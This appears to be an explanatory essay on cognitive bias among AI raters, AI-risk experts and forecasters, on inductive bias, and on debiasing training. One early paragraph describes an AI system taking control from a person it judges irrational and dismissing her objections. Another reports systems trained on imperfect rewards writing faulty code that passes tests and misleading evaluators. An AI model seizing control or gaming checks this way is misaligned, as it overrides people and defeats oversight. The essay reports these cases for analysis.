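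Many rating tasks already include a normative assumption. If the instructions tell raters to choose the more accurate answer, the developer knows that choosing an answer because it is longer is an error. Deciding what counts as an error is much harder when raters judge personal advice. A rater who prefers a reassuring reply may be making a mistake, or she may want reassurance.

Treating people as biased also carries a risk, because an AI system that models a person as bad at pursuing her own goals can score better by taking decisions away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot designed to serve an irrational person's preferences would have a reason to take control from her. If the robot were also wrong about what she wanted, it might treat her objections as more evidence that she is irrational.

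### Where tests and proofs can replace the rater

Sometimes a computer can check an answer, so the developer does not need to infer anything from human choices. The developer can run a program against tests, and proof-checking software can verify every step of a formal proof. Being long or confident does not help an answer pass such a check, which amounts to setting $w$ to zero in the choice model.

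In an additional experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded their systems for correct answers and for programs that passed every test in the benchmark. Correctness rose, and evaluators approved far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the imperfect rewards. This supports the view that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, although the system for the reading task still worked from shortened passages.

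In the main programming experiment, the system was rewarded for passing two simple tests. A computer can verify this exactly, but the system still learned to write faulty programs that passed such tests. The researchers had modelled the reward on how people test code, so it missed the same kinds of errors that people miss, even without a human rater. The benchmark has an average of 34 tests per problem, which makes passing by luck much harder, but even a large set of tests covers only the cases its writers thought to include.

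A proof checker gives a stronger guarantee, because a proof holds for every case the theorem covers. But it cannot check whether the theorem states what people meant. Suppose someone asks for a proof that a program sorts a list, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. A person has to notice that the statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input, and bias or inattention can affect that judgement too.

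Rewarding correct answers does not ensure good explanations either. In the additional reading experiment, the reward depended only on the system's answer, so better arguments earned it nothing. Evaluators generally found the arguments unconvincing and often said they were unsure. When no computer can check an answer, the person approving it needs an explanation they can follow, and rewarding good explanations usually requires people to judge them.

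Tests can't fully check much of the work people want from AI systems. Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, and a sound proof can be useless for the decision at hand. A computer may be able to check the calculations in a research plan or in an assessment of whether a model is safe to release, but someone still has to judge whether the plan addresses the right problem and whether the evidence is good enough.

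## Bias in expert judgements about AI risk

Even when a computer can check an AI system's work, someone has to decide whether the system is safe enough to build or release. Bias arguably matters most in that decision, because people are less likely to discover their mistakes in time to correct them. A reviewer who approves faulty code may find out within the hour, but someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% when it is really 10% will probably never find out unless the catastrophe happens.

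### Why experience may not correct the experts

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposing views of expert intuition, but in 2009 they agreed that experts develop good intuition if their field has stable regularities, they get enough practice, and feedback is rapid and clear. Chess players and firefighters meet these conditions, but stock-pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. Seth Herd argues in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* that people who forecast the effects of AI are in the same position as stock-pickers, or a worse one, because the events they care about have never happened.

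Some release decisions do get quick feedback. A developer soon learns whether users can get around a safeguard, and can become good at predicting which safeguards will hold. But that practice may not help it judge whether a system would ever escape the developer's control.

Hindsight can also distort what people learn from an accident. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes an experiment based on a real legal case, in which a city had decided not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge. Participants had to call the city negligent if it should have foreseen a flood risk above 10%. Only 24% of those who had the city's original information thought it needed to take precautions, but 57% of those who knew that a flood had followed called it negligent. Telling participants to avoid hindsight bias made no difference (56%). After an AI accident,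 investigators may likewise think the warning signs were more obvious than they were, and guard against a repeat of that accident instead of preparing for other surprises.

Yudkowsky reasons that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so anyone who destroys it will probably do so by mistake. He argues that high stakes won't prevent the mistake. People in bias experiments don't err on purpose, and offering them money, in one case the equivalent of three months' salary, doesn't generally eliminate their errors.

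People may be able to correct some errors by trying harder. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) cites an experiment on the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a combination of two things as likelier than one of them alone. Mild incentives cut the error rate from 58% to 33%. That problem has a known answer, which people can often find with more effort, but effort helps less when nobody knows the right method.

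### From laboratory results to release decisions

Davies and Roy-Stang discuss how 20 biases could affect AI developers, policymakers and the public. Their paper reviews existing research and proposes experiments on AI decisions but reports none, and they left out biases for which they found weak evidence or no good AI example. The number of biases they list therefore doesn't show how large the problem is. Each bias needs its own argument for why a laboratory result should apply to a decision about AI.

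The argument is fairly good for overconfidence, because researchers have found it in experts doing their own jobs. Yudkowsky cites a study of seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. All seven engineers judged the same embankment, so one unusual case could have misled them all. But a larger study, with 1,531 patients, also found overconfidence in doctors. When they were on average 88% sure that a patient with a cough had pneumonia, fewer than 20% of those patients had it.

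Errors of this size could easily change a release decision. Suppose releasing a system brings a benefit of 1 unit and a serious failure would cause a loss of 50. Release is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below 2%, so experts who put it at 1% would release the system. But if the events they rate at 1% actually happen 10% of the time, the expected loss is 5 units, five times the benefit. Still, we can't apply a correction based on engineers or doctors to AI developers, because overconfidence varies with the task and even with the wording of the question.

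Applying the illusion of control to AI developers requires more extrapolation. In experiments since the 1970s, people have overestimated their influence over outcomes, including some that depended entirely on chance. Davies and Roy-Stang infer that developers may think their systems more predictable and obedient than they are, especially when racing competitors, since there is evidence that stress and competition make the illusion worse. AI systems usually do what their developers ask, so developers do have a good deal of real control. But someone who sees a system obey 99 times out of 100 may start to treat it as if it always obeys. The review suggests testing this by having people work with AI systems that follow instructions 100%, 90% or 80% of the time and asking them how much control they have.

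A well-replicated bias can still have little bearing on AI. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, an effect that a 1989 meta-analysis by Robert Bornstein examined across 208 experiments. Developers who spend months with a system might grow fond of it and judge it too kindly, but liking a system is different from thinking it safe, and those months also provide evidence about how it behaves. Escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action, is a stronger reason for concern because researchers have found it in software teams. A team that had built a powerful system and couldn't make it safe might keep patching it long after it should have started again.

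### How a wish could shape a belief

Herd thinks motivated reasoning is a side effect of how the brain learns from reward. *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the idea with lions. If a lion mauls you in lion country, your brain should make you less inclined to go back, which it does by lowering the value of plans that turn out worse than expected. Vision can't learn in the same way. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so a visual system that learned from reward would learn not to see lions, leaving you unable to avoid them.

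Many activities lie between carrying out a plan and seeing. Turning your head to look at a yellowish blur is an action, so reward can affect whether you do it, even though its purpose is to find something out. Similarly, people who dread learning that they owe tax may learn not to open their accounts, even though they can't convince themselves that they have paid.

On Herd's account, complex reasoning contains many small choices like this about what to attend to next. When a thought might force someone to admit a mistake and rework related beliefs, they anticipate discomfort and their attention moves elsewhere, often before they have consciously considered the thought. Being right is also rewarding, which is why people don't believe whatever they like. Caring about the truth gives some protection, but it is still more comfortable to find that one was already right.

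The blog post calls its version speculative, and neither piece tests the mechanism on people who assess AI. Better evidence exists that motives affect reasoning in general. Differences in prior beliefs can look like motivated reasoning, so the clearest evidence comes from experiments that create the motive. In a 2002 study by Erica Dawson and colleagues, about half the participants properly looked for disconfirming evidence in Wason's card task when the rule implied that they might die early, compared with about 15% otherwise. Herd concludes that motivation probably causes a good part of confirmation bias, but not all.

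### Five places where bias can enter

Suppose an engineer hopes that her company's new model is ready for release. Herd identifies five points at which bias could affect her judgement.

Experts' judgements about AI risk can depend on how the question is framed. An expert might ask whether anyone has shown a model to be dangerous, or whether anyone has shown it to be safe. Herd illustrates this with two well-known estimates of the risk from AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for a catastrophe, including people developing advanced AI, the AI having bad goals, and people failing to correct them. He multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%, and later raised his estimate to 10%. Nate Soares instead listed things that must all go right for humanity to *avoid* catastrophe, and put the risk above 90%.

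Both structures are legitimate, but they are prone to different errors. Carlsmith's 5% corresponds to an average of about 61% for each of the six steps. If each probability should have been 10 points higher, the product would be about 12%, so small underestimates at every step make disaster look much less likely than it is. In Soares's structure, small underestimates of the chance that each thing goes right make disaster look more likely than it is. The two estimates also answer somewhat different questions, because Carlsmith's includes the chance that nobody develops advanced AI, whereas Soares assumes that somebody does.

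Next, the engineer chooses which test reports to read, and may start with the tests the model passed. She then evaluates the reports, and may look harder for flaws in tests the model failed. Later she has to remember the arguments, and the evidence for bias at this stage is mixed. Herd suggests that people may remember the most irritating objections. If those are the weakest, the engineer will find the opposing case easy to dismiss, but if they are the strongest, her memory could make her less biased.

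An expert also consults people she trusts, and she is more likely to trust people who agree with her. If their opinions rest on the same evidence, counting each one separately can make that evidence seem stronger than it is. Suppose Anna concludes from her evidence that a model is three times as likely to be safe as unsafe, a 75% probability of safety. Ben has no evidence of his own but adopts Anna's view. Carla hears both, treats them as independent, and multiplies 3 by 3 to get odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. She should have stayed at 75%, because Ben's opinion added no evidence.

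### How much the biases could add up to

Suppose each of the five stages multiplies the odds of the conclusion someone favours by 1.2. If all five push the same way, together they multiply the odds by

$$1.2^5 \approx 2.49$$

Someone whose unbiased estimate would be 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, ends up at 71%, while someone with the same evidence and the opposite preference ends up at 29%. The bias would be hard to notice at each stage because it would move a 50% estimate only to 55%.

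Herd's own estimates are larger. He assigns a multiplier to each stage, then includes every bias a second time to account for the influence of other people, whose own biases affected how they chose, judged and remembered evidence. The table combines these social multipliers into one column.

| Type of thinker | Framing | Selection | Evaluation | Memory | Other people's biases | Total | Total after adjustment | An unbiased 50% becomes |
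|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful about bias | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.39 | 58% |
| Careful mainly about what to read | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 1.69 | 2.86 | 2.30 | 69% |
| Typical | 1.25 | 1.9 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 3.08 | 9.01 | 6.60 | 86% |
| Motivated, in an echo chamber | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 10.1 | 63.5 | 44.7 | 97% |

Herd's example of a person who is careful mainly about what to read is a caricature of an average scientist. He calls the framing figures a "pure wild guess", and he bases the social figures mostly on an assumption that other people's biases are about as large as one's own. He invites readers to replace his numbers but stands by the claim that biases compound. No study has measured the total effect.

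The adjustment allows for biases that don't all push the same way. Herd guesses a correlation of 0.7 and multiplies the part of the total multiplier above 1 by that number. It would make more sense to multiply the logarithm of the total by 0.7, because multipliers combine by adding their logarithms. For the typical thinker, this gives a multiplier of 4.7 instead of 6.6 and a final estimate of 82% instead of 86%, so the choice of method matters little here.

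The direction of the biases matters much more. In the simpler example, if three stages favour release and two oppose it, the net effect is to multiply the odds by 1.2, which raises 50% to only 55%. A strong wish for one answer would tend to bias the stages in the same direction. An engineer who wants to release the model but also prides herself on finding flaws has motives that partly cancel.

The stages may also overlap. If the engineer reads only favourable reports, she has no unfavourable ones to undervalue, so biased evaluation has less effect. Studies of one stage may already include the effects of another. Herd notes this problem in surveys where people rate both a source and its evidence, because people tend to like sources that agree with them. If two of the five multipliers only repeated the effects of others, the combined multiplier would be 1.2³, or 1.73, and 50% would become 63%.

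The largest difficulty is turning laboratory results into multipliers. Herd's 1.9 for selection comes from an odds ratio for choosing articles, which doesn't measure how much reading them changes anyone's mind. Suppose someone reads 14 articles for her view and 10 against. The four extra articles multiply her odds by 1.46 if each article changes them by a factor of 1.1, and by 5.1 if each changes them by a factor of 1.5. Likewise, giving favourable evidence 12% too much weight has a larger effect when there is more evidence. The true total could therefore be well below or well above Herd's figure.

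Biases plausibly compound, but modest ones wouldn't explain every disagreement about AI risk. A 90% risk has odds of 9 to 1, which is 171 times the odds of a 5% risk. For two people with the same evidence and opposite biases to end up that far apart, each would need to be off by a factor of about 1.67 at each of the five stages. With a factor of 1.2, their odds would differ by a factor of only about 6. The rest of the gap would have to come from having different evidence, answering different questions or starting from different assumptions.

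### Why a bias does not show who is wrong

Almost any bias can make AI seem either more or less dangerous. Davies and Roy-Stang point out that a film about killer robots may make AI seem more dangerous, while having no memory of a human extinction may make one seem impossible. Repeated headlines about doom can make it seem more likely, and repeated advertising can make AI seem safer. Yudkowsky cites experiments by Melissa Finucane and colleagues in which people who learned that a technology had greater benefits thought it less risky, and people who learned that it had greater risks thought it less beneficial. Enthusiasts and critics of AI could both be making this mistake.

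Financial and career incentives can bias expert judgements about AI risk in either direction. A developer's employees have financial reasons to believe its product is safe, while someone who has spent years warning about AI has a reputation that depends on the danger being real. Nobody has made the measurements needed to find the net effect of these incentives.

People may also diagnose their opponents' biases instead of answering their arguments. Yudkowsky warns that people who learn about biases but look for them only in others' arguments become better at rejecting evidence and slower to change their minds. He advises anyone who suspects an opponent of bias to identify the factual errors first, because if there are none, the opponent's psychology doesn't matter. For example, estimating the chance of an asteroid strike requires studying astronomy and the historical record, not speculating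 about why people enjoy disaster stories.

This is right about arguments that one can check. But a minister who can't follow the technical case has to rely partly on who is making it, and she can reasonably give less weight to a safety claim from a company that profits from releasing the system. The company's interest is a reason to ask for an independent check, but it isn't evidence that the system is unsafe.

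The remaining objection is that some experts have earned their confidence. In comments on his essay, Herd agrees that confidence is often justified on narrow questions, but says problems start when people carry it over to broader ones. Other commenters reported that they had been underconfident in calibration exercises. Telling everyone to be less sure would make such people less accurate. Someone whose 90% predictions come true 90% of the time has an average squared error of 0.09, which would rise to 0.13 if they said 70% instead.

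It is also unclear what being less sure about AI risk would mean. Moving every estimate to 50% would raise Carlsmith's estimate tenfold and lower Soares's by almost half. A probability of 50% is no more neutral than any other unless there is some reason to start from it. Herd's table uses 50% as an illustration but doesn't include such a reason.

### Forecasts of AI progress as a test

Forecasts of AI capabilities provide a partial check on expert judgement, because many of them can be tested within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. In 2026 it published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, which concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert it surveyed was substantially underestimating progress.

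An error by the median expert is more worrying than errors by a few individuals, because a larger panel wouldn't correct it. A government that relied on the median forecast would tend to prepare too late.

The finding shows which way the experts erred but not why, because several causes could have produced the same forecasts. Experts may have extrapolated from a period of slower progress, a reasonable method that fails when the trend changes. Or they may have wanted to avoid sounding alarmist, or lacked information about unreleased systems.

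Individual forecasters can err the other way. Yudkowsky once gave a 90% chance that somebody would develop artificial intelligence between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018. By 2008 he regarded this as "complete gibberish". He thought he had given too narrow a range for something nobody knew how to predict.

Experts who underestimate AI progress do not necessarily underestimate the danger. Faster progress leaves less time to make systems safe, so experts who did not foresee it may have underestimated the risk. But an expert could underestimate how fast capabilities will grow and still overestimate the chance that a capable system would turn on people. Benchmark scores can also rise faster than a system's usefulness at work, so an expert might be wrong about the scores and roughly right about the effects.

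A fairer test of the people who approve releases would use questions closer to their decisions. Before each release, they could record the probability that outside testers will defeat a particular safeguard within a month, or that the developer will have to withdraw the system within a year. After a few dozen forecasts, the developer could compare them with what happened and see whether these people tend to underestimate or overestimate the risks. The developer would still have to guess whether they make the same error about catastrophes.

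## Whether unbiased reasoning is possible in principle

Experts who compare their forecasts with what happened may become less biased. But there are arguments that nobody could become free of bias, however good the feedback. People can't learn from limited data without assuming something beforehand. A mind with limited time and memory does best by taking shortcuts, and good shortcuts can err systematically. And anyone who checks their own mind for bias has to use that same mind to do it. Each argument is partly right, but "bias" doesn't mean the same thing in all of them, and they rule out less than they seem to.

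### Learning from limited data

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use a simple example to explain a general result about learning. Someone eats oatmeal every morning and tries to predict whether it will be tasty, using only what happened on earlier mornings. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods, such as "always say tasty". Each method gets all three mornings right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in another three, and none right in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is therefore right half the time.

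David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved more general versions of this in the 1990s. Every method scores 50% on yes-or-no questions about cases the learner has not seen, when averaged over all possible problems.

Wolpert averaged over all possible histories and concluded that all learning methods are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald disagree, because the average gives every history equal weight. If three bowls can each be tasty or not, there are eight possible histories. Two of them begin with two tasty bowls, and the third bowl is tasty in only one of those two. Weighting the histories equally therefore means assuming that earlier bowls are no help in predicting the next one, which makes learning impossible. It still follows that no method can succeed in every possible world by using data alone. To beat chance, a method has to treat some histories as more likely than others before the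 first bowl arrives.

Experience can't supply that first assumption. People expect the future to resemble the past because it has done so before, but *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that this is circular, because it is itself an inference from past to future. David Hume made the same argument in the eighteenth century. One popular reply is to prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), that preference is enough for learning about things that are in fact simple. But relying on it still means assuming that the world is fairly simple.

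Vision needs assumptions too. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) describes shaded circles on a flat page, some of which look like bumps and others like hollows because human vision relies on the assumption that light comes from above. A deep-sea creature that usually got its light from below would probably see the bumps as hollows. Many different scenes could cast the same pattern of light on the retina, so without some such assumption nobody could see depth in it.

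Computer scientists call such an assumption an inductive bias. The term goes back to Tom Mitchell, whose 1980 definition, quoted by Gordon and desJardins, covers any reason for choosing between generalisations other than whether they fit the examples. An inductive bias is not necessarily a cognitive bias, because it need not depart from any standard of good reasoning. For example, someone who expects a third tasty bowl after two is choosing between predictions that the data allow, which is a mistake only if such a standard forbids it.

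### How a bias can reduce error

Statistical bias, the gap between the average estimate and the truth, can even make estimates more accurate. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 2, and a measurement $X$ is right on average but has a variance of 4. Reporting $X$ as it stands gives an expected squared error of 4. Multiplying it by 0.8 first gives estimates that average 1.6, which is too low, but they also scatter less:

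$$E[(0.8X-2)^2]=(1.6-2)^2+0.8^2\times 4=0.16+2.56=2.72$$

Multiplying by 0.8 pulls every estimate towards zero, so it reduces the error only if the true value is fairly close to zero, which in this example means between −6 and 6. If the true value were 10, the error would rise from 4 to 6.56. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives the same factor of 0.8 for someone who starts out thinking the value is near zero, with a standard deviation of 4, so the bias amounts to a prior assumption about the value.

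The benefit also disappears as data accumulate, because averaging more independent measurements leaves less scatter for the multiplication to reduce. If the true value is 2, multiplying by 0.8 stops helping at nine measurements. With 100 measurements, it raises the expected squared error from 0.04 to about 0.19.

Whether the person who multiplies by 0.8 has a cognitive bias depends on the standard. She does better than the person who reports $X$ if she should minimize her expected error, but she fails systematically if she should be right on average.

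### Limited time and memory

Even someone with good assumptions may not have time to work out everything that follows from them. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose judging a mind by how well it uses the time and computing power it has. The best strategy is the one with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the value of the time and computing power it uses. This trade-off is central to their approach, but not to Gigerenzer's ecological rationality.

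Lieder, Griffiths and their colleagues have explained anchoring as the result of a rational trade-off between accuracy and effort. In a simplified version, the right answer is 50 and someone starts from an anchor of 10. Each round of thinking halves her remaining error but takes effort that she counts as equal to 4 points of error. Three rounds take her to 30, 40 and then 45, so her remaining error and effort total 5 + 12 = 17. The total would be 18 if she stopped a round earlier and 18.5 if she went on for a fourth. She should therefore stop at 45, and someone who started from 90 should stop at 55. Both answers are too close to their anchors, even though both people have used their time as well as possible.

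If each point of error mattered twice as much, a fourth round would be worthwhile and she would stop at 47.5. The bias shrinks when the stakes are higher or thinking takes less effort, but in this model it never quite disappears as long as thinking takes some effort.

Saving effort can't explain every case of anchoring. If it did, paying people for accuracy should have made them adjust further from the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, and it didn't. Limited resources also don't always make systematic error the best choice. A person in a hurry could make rough guesses that are right on average but vary widely, and whether that beats a biased shortcut depends on the problem. The limits can also be loosened, since pen and paper give people more memory and a later deadline gives them more time.

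### Criticising bias when everyone needs it

If all inquiry needs bias, it is hard to see how anyone can object to bias, a problem the philosopher Louise Antony called the "bias paradox" in 1993. Feminist critics had argued that nobody can be impartial, because everyone's knowledge depends on their position in the world. They had also criticised male philosophers for being partial, but if impartiality is impossible, it is unclear what those philosophers had done wrong.

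Antony originally separated biases that lead people towards the truth from those that lead them away. In *The Importance of Being Partial*, Antony (2022) adds that the same bias can do either, depending on where people use it. For example, people accept that "ticks carry Lyme disease" even though only a tiny fraction of ticks do. Antony draws on Sarah-Jane Leslie's view that people readily treat a dangerous trait of a few members as part of the nature of the whole kind. This tendency makes people sensibly cautious about ticks, but it leads to prejudice if they apply it to a religious group after a few of its members commit an attack.

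Antony is much less forgiving of a bias towards what one wants to be true. Someone who prefers simple theories will make bad predictions if the world isn't simple, and can learn from them. The facts don't correct a wish in this way. She therefore defines objectivity as having no stake in an inquiry's outcome. Her example of a lack of objectivity is the 2004 presidential election in Ohio, where the official in charge of election policy was also an honorary co-chair of George W. Bush's campaign in the state.

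Her remedy is to involve people whose interests differ. In the error equation, this turns a shared bias into scatter, which averaging reduces. It wouldn't work for the inductive biases that Antony thinks all humans are born with, because everyone in the group would have them.

#### Kelly's definition

Thomas Kelly defines bias in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. This is close to psychologists' definition of cognitive bias, and it offers another way to resolve the paradox. If no genuine norm forbids the assumptions that learning requires, making them is not a bias in this sense.

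It is hard to say which norms are genuine. People who believed that the sun went round the earth were wrong, but they were following the evidence they had. A reviewer of Kelly's *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Kelly's account makes them biased, since their beliefs departed from the truth. The reviewer thinks the genuine norm is to fit one's beliefs to the evidence, which someone can do perfectly and still be wrong. That seems the better standard for judging a person. But an organisation that relies on a person's answers needs to know how far they are from the truth, even if the person reasoned well.

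The review also argues that Kelly counts too much as bias. A basketball referee who misapplies the same rule against both teams departs from the rules systematically, but most people would call him incompetent rather than biased. Kelly says he is refining the everyday concept for theoretical purposes and doesn't need to match every ordinary use of the word.

Johnson defends a broader definition, on which a bias is whatever settles a question that the evidence leaves open. By this definition, the assumption about light is a useful bias. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* that many typical cases of bias don't fit this definition. A man who rejects a mathematics student with excellent grades because she is a woman has plenty of evidence and is ignoring it. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters here because bias is unavoidable only in Johnson's sense, and the fact that everyone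 needs inductive assumptions doesn't excuse the man for ignoring evidence.

### Whether partiality is ever justified

Not everyone agrees that beliefs should follow the evidence. *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2021) reviews experiments in which participants approved of beliefs they knew went against the evidence. In one, a groom had evidence that his chance of divorce was high, but participants thought he was more justified in believing it was 0% than in believing it was 70%. In another, participants wanted someone deciding whether to open a small business to be realistic, but wanted someone who had already opened one to be overconfident.

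Philosophers have defended partiality of this kind in two ways. Some think the harm a false belief would do affects how much evidence the belief needs, so it might take more evidence to believe that a friend is a thief than that a stranger is. Others think loyalty or good consequences can themselves be reasons for a belief. Cusimano and Lombrozo find that each of the usual arguments for strict impartiality faces a serious objection. For instance, if accuracy is valuable because it leads to better outcomes, people should give it up whenever a false belief would do more good. They leave open which kinds of partiality are justified.

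A person can often get the benefit of a biased belief by changing how she acts instead of what she believes. She can think it 60% likely that her friend took the money and still refuse to accuse him until she has better evidence. Cusimano and Lombrozo describe a similar separation between belief and action that is widely accepted in science, where values may determine how much evidence people need before distributing a vaccine but shouldn't affect whether scientists believe it is safe.

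The harder cases are those where holding the belief is itself beneficial, such as hope that comforts a dying husband or wife. But people seem to overestimate how often this happens. Cusimano and Lombrozo describe experiments in which some participants were falsely told they were doing well at a task, such as a maths test or guessing people's ages, and others were falsely told they were doing badly. Those given good news never outperformed those given bad news, although a separate group, who could earn money by predicting the results correctly, expected that they would.

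### Checking a mind with itself

People who agree on a standard still have to find out whether they meet it. Suppose Maya suspects that she goes easy on studies that support her views. If she rereads them, she is relying on the judgement she doubts. If she asks a colleague, she has to decide whether the colleague is fair. A statistical test helps only if she has reason to trust it. Wherever she stops, she is relying on something she hasn't checked. Philosophers call the general problem the problem of the criterion. We seem to need to know some truths before we can tell which methods are reliable, and to need a reliable method before we can tell which beliefs are true.

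Yudkowsky argues in *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws* that a flawed mind can still detect some of its flaws and correct for them. He once asked people in a chatroom whether they expected a nuclear war within 20 years. One man didn't expect one for 100 years, because nobody involved was interested in one at the moment. Asked why he extended the forecast to a century, he answered, "Pure hope." He would have had the same hope whether or not a war was coming, so his hope is no evidence about the future. Anyone who notices this can give the forecast less weight. Yudkowsky claims that corrections like this leave the mind imperfect but make it far more powerful.

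The Müller-Lyer illusion shows how such a correction can work. Two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who measures them with a ruler relies on the same eyesight, but the arrowheads don't affect how she reads the numbers. The lines still look unequal, but she no longer believes they are. She can correct the error without perfect eyesight, as long as she has a check that the illusion doesn't distort in the same way.

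Repeating a check helps only if the new check can give a different result from the first. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 50% chance that bias has distorted one of her conclusions. Her way of checking would catch a distortion 60% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time. If she finds nothing, the probability of a distortion falls to 31%. If a second, equally good check with independent errors also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 16%. If the second check always gives the same result as the first, the probability stays at 31% no matter how many times she repeats it.

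Introspection is a poor source of independent checks on reasoning. Johnson notes that scientists discovered the assumption about light by studying vision, and that nobody can notice it by introspection alone. Similarly, a chess player can be aware of each move she makes and still be surprised when an opponent complains that she always brings her queen out early. People also tend to judge their own reasoning by the norms they already follow, and so find nothing wrong with it. Kelly uses this tendency to explain the bias blind spot.

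Kelly suspects that self-correction helps people most when their views are already accurate. Such people tend to be good at choosing whom to trust on a subject, which makes their views more accurate still, while people who start out biased trust the wrong sources and their views get worse. This is speculation, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means that people who can correct themselves won't necessarily do so.

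Philosophers also disagree about whether a reliable person has to pass such a check before she knows anything. Kelly thinks that someone born believing that snakes are dangerous can know it without evidence, if evolution gave people that belief because it was true. The Notre Dame reviewer imagines a blindfolded man with an inborn sense of direction who points north ten times out of ten but has no evidence that he can do it. The reviewer thinks this man is only guessing well. On either view, the man has good reason to trust his sense of direction once somebody tells him his results.

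### Three meanings of escape

"Escaping" bias could mean having none, having less, or having a bias for which someone else compensates.

Nobody who learns from limited data can avoid inductive bias. Whether anyone could avoid cognitive bias depends on the standard. People with limited time can't always give the answer they would reach with unlimited time, but these limits don't rule out reasoning as well as anyone could with the same evidence and time. Many experiments on bias show people missing that easier standard. For example, Tversky and Kahneman's participants didn't rely on the base rate when given a worthless description, though noticing that it was worthless and using the base rate would have taken no extra time.

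People have to use their own minds to check themselves for bias, so they can't prove they are unbiased without trusting some of their own reasoning, but they might still be unbiased.

Even if all three arguments are correct, people can still become less biased. They need some assumptions, but they can replace bad ones with better ones. They can also think for longer when more is at stake, and find checks that a particular bias doesn't distort.

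An outside observer can also compensate for a person's bias. Suppose an observer has tested the person in the anchoring example on questions with known answers, and found that she always moves seven-eighths of the way from her starting point to the right answer. If she starts from 10 and answers 45, the observer can work out that the right answer is 50. He can do this even if he has biases of his own, but he is assuming that her error carries over to new questions, as a developer does when correcting for its raters' bias.

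Correcting a bias can increase the overall error. In the measurement example, someone who received only the estimate of $0.8X$ could remove the bias completely by dividing it by 0.8, but this would restore the original scatter and raise the expected squared error from 2.72 to 4. The same correction would cut the expected squared error of the average of 100 such estimates from about 0.19 to 0.04. An organisation that pools many judgements therefore has more to gain from correcting a shared bias than someone who relies on a single judgement.

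## Whether training makes people reason with less bias

An organisation that has measured its reviewers' biases can correct for them afterwards, but it might do better to train the reviewers to make fewer errors. To be useful, the training has to reduce bias, and the improvement has to last for months, which psychologists call retention. The improvement also has to carry over to problems that don't resemble the exercises, which they call transfer, even when nobody has mentioned bias. A reviewer who learns to look for counterexamples in Wason's card task may solve every later card task and still read only the favourable reports when she assesses a new AI model.

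### The average effect of teaching people about bias

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials of debiasing training for students, with 10,941 participants. They pooled results from 41 studies that measured how often people committed a bias. Trained students did better than control groups by an average of 0.26 standard deviations of individual scores ($g = 0.26$, 95% interval 0.14 to 0.39).

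If scores follow a bell curve, the share of untrained people who score below the median trained person is

$$\Phi(0.26)\approx 0.60$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its average. The median trained person therefore lands at about the 60th percentile of the untrained, and the interval runs from the 56th percentile to the 65th. A randomly chosen trained person would beat a randomly chosen untrained one about 57% of the time. If half of the untrained students made a particular error, a shift of this size would bring the figure down to about 40%.

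The true effect may be smaller. Swaryandini and colleagues judged every study to have an unclear or high "risk of bias", which here means weaknesses in design or reporting that could distort a trial's result. They also found some risk of publication bias. If trials that find no benefit tend to go unpublished, the average of the published ones is too high.

In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, two of the researchers write that overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback, but confirmation bias proved "almost impossible to budge". The meta-analysis also lists representativeness among the biases that seemed difficult to overcome. Educational games did better than lectures, and courses on several biases did better than courses on one. These comparisons are less reliable than the overall average because nobody randomly assigned trials to a bias or a teaching method, so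 the trials on overconfidence, for example, may have used better courses.

The result for confirmation bias is discouraging for oversight. Recchia and colleagues found that people's research made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, and attributed this to confirmation bias.

A modest reduction in a shared bias can still be worth having. The reviewers in the earlier example put an AI system's error rate 4 points too low on average. If training cut this bias by a fifth, to 3.2 points, the squared error that adding reviewers can't remove would fall from 16 to about 10. But the decisions based on their estimates would hardly change. A developer that rejects systems with an estimated error rate above 5% would release systems with a true rate of up to 8.2%, compared with 9% before the training.

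Ghassani Swaryandini, who led the research, told the University of Queensland (2025) that people can never be completely free of bias. The trials compared averages and weren't designed to test that claim, but such a small average gain gives no reason to doubt it.

### Whether the effect lasts and carries over

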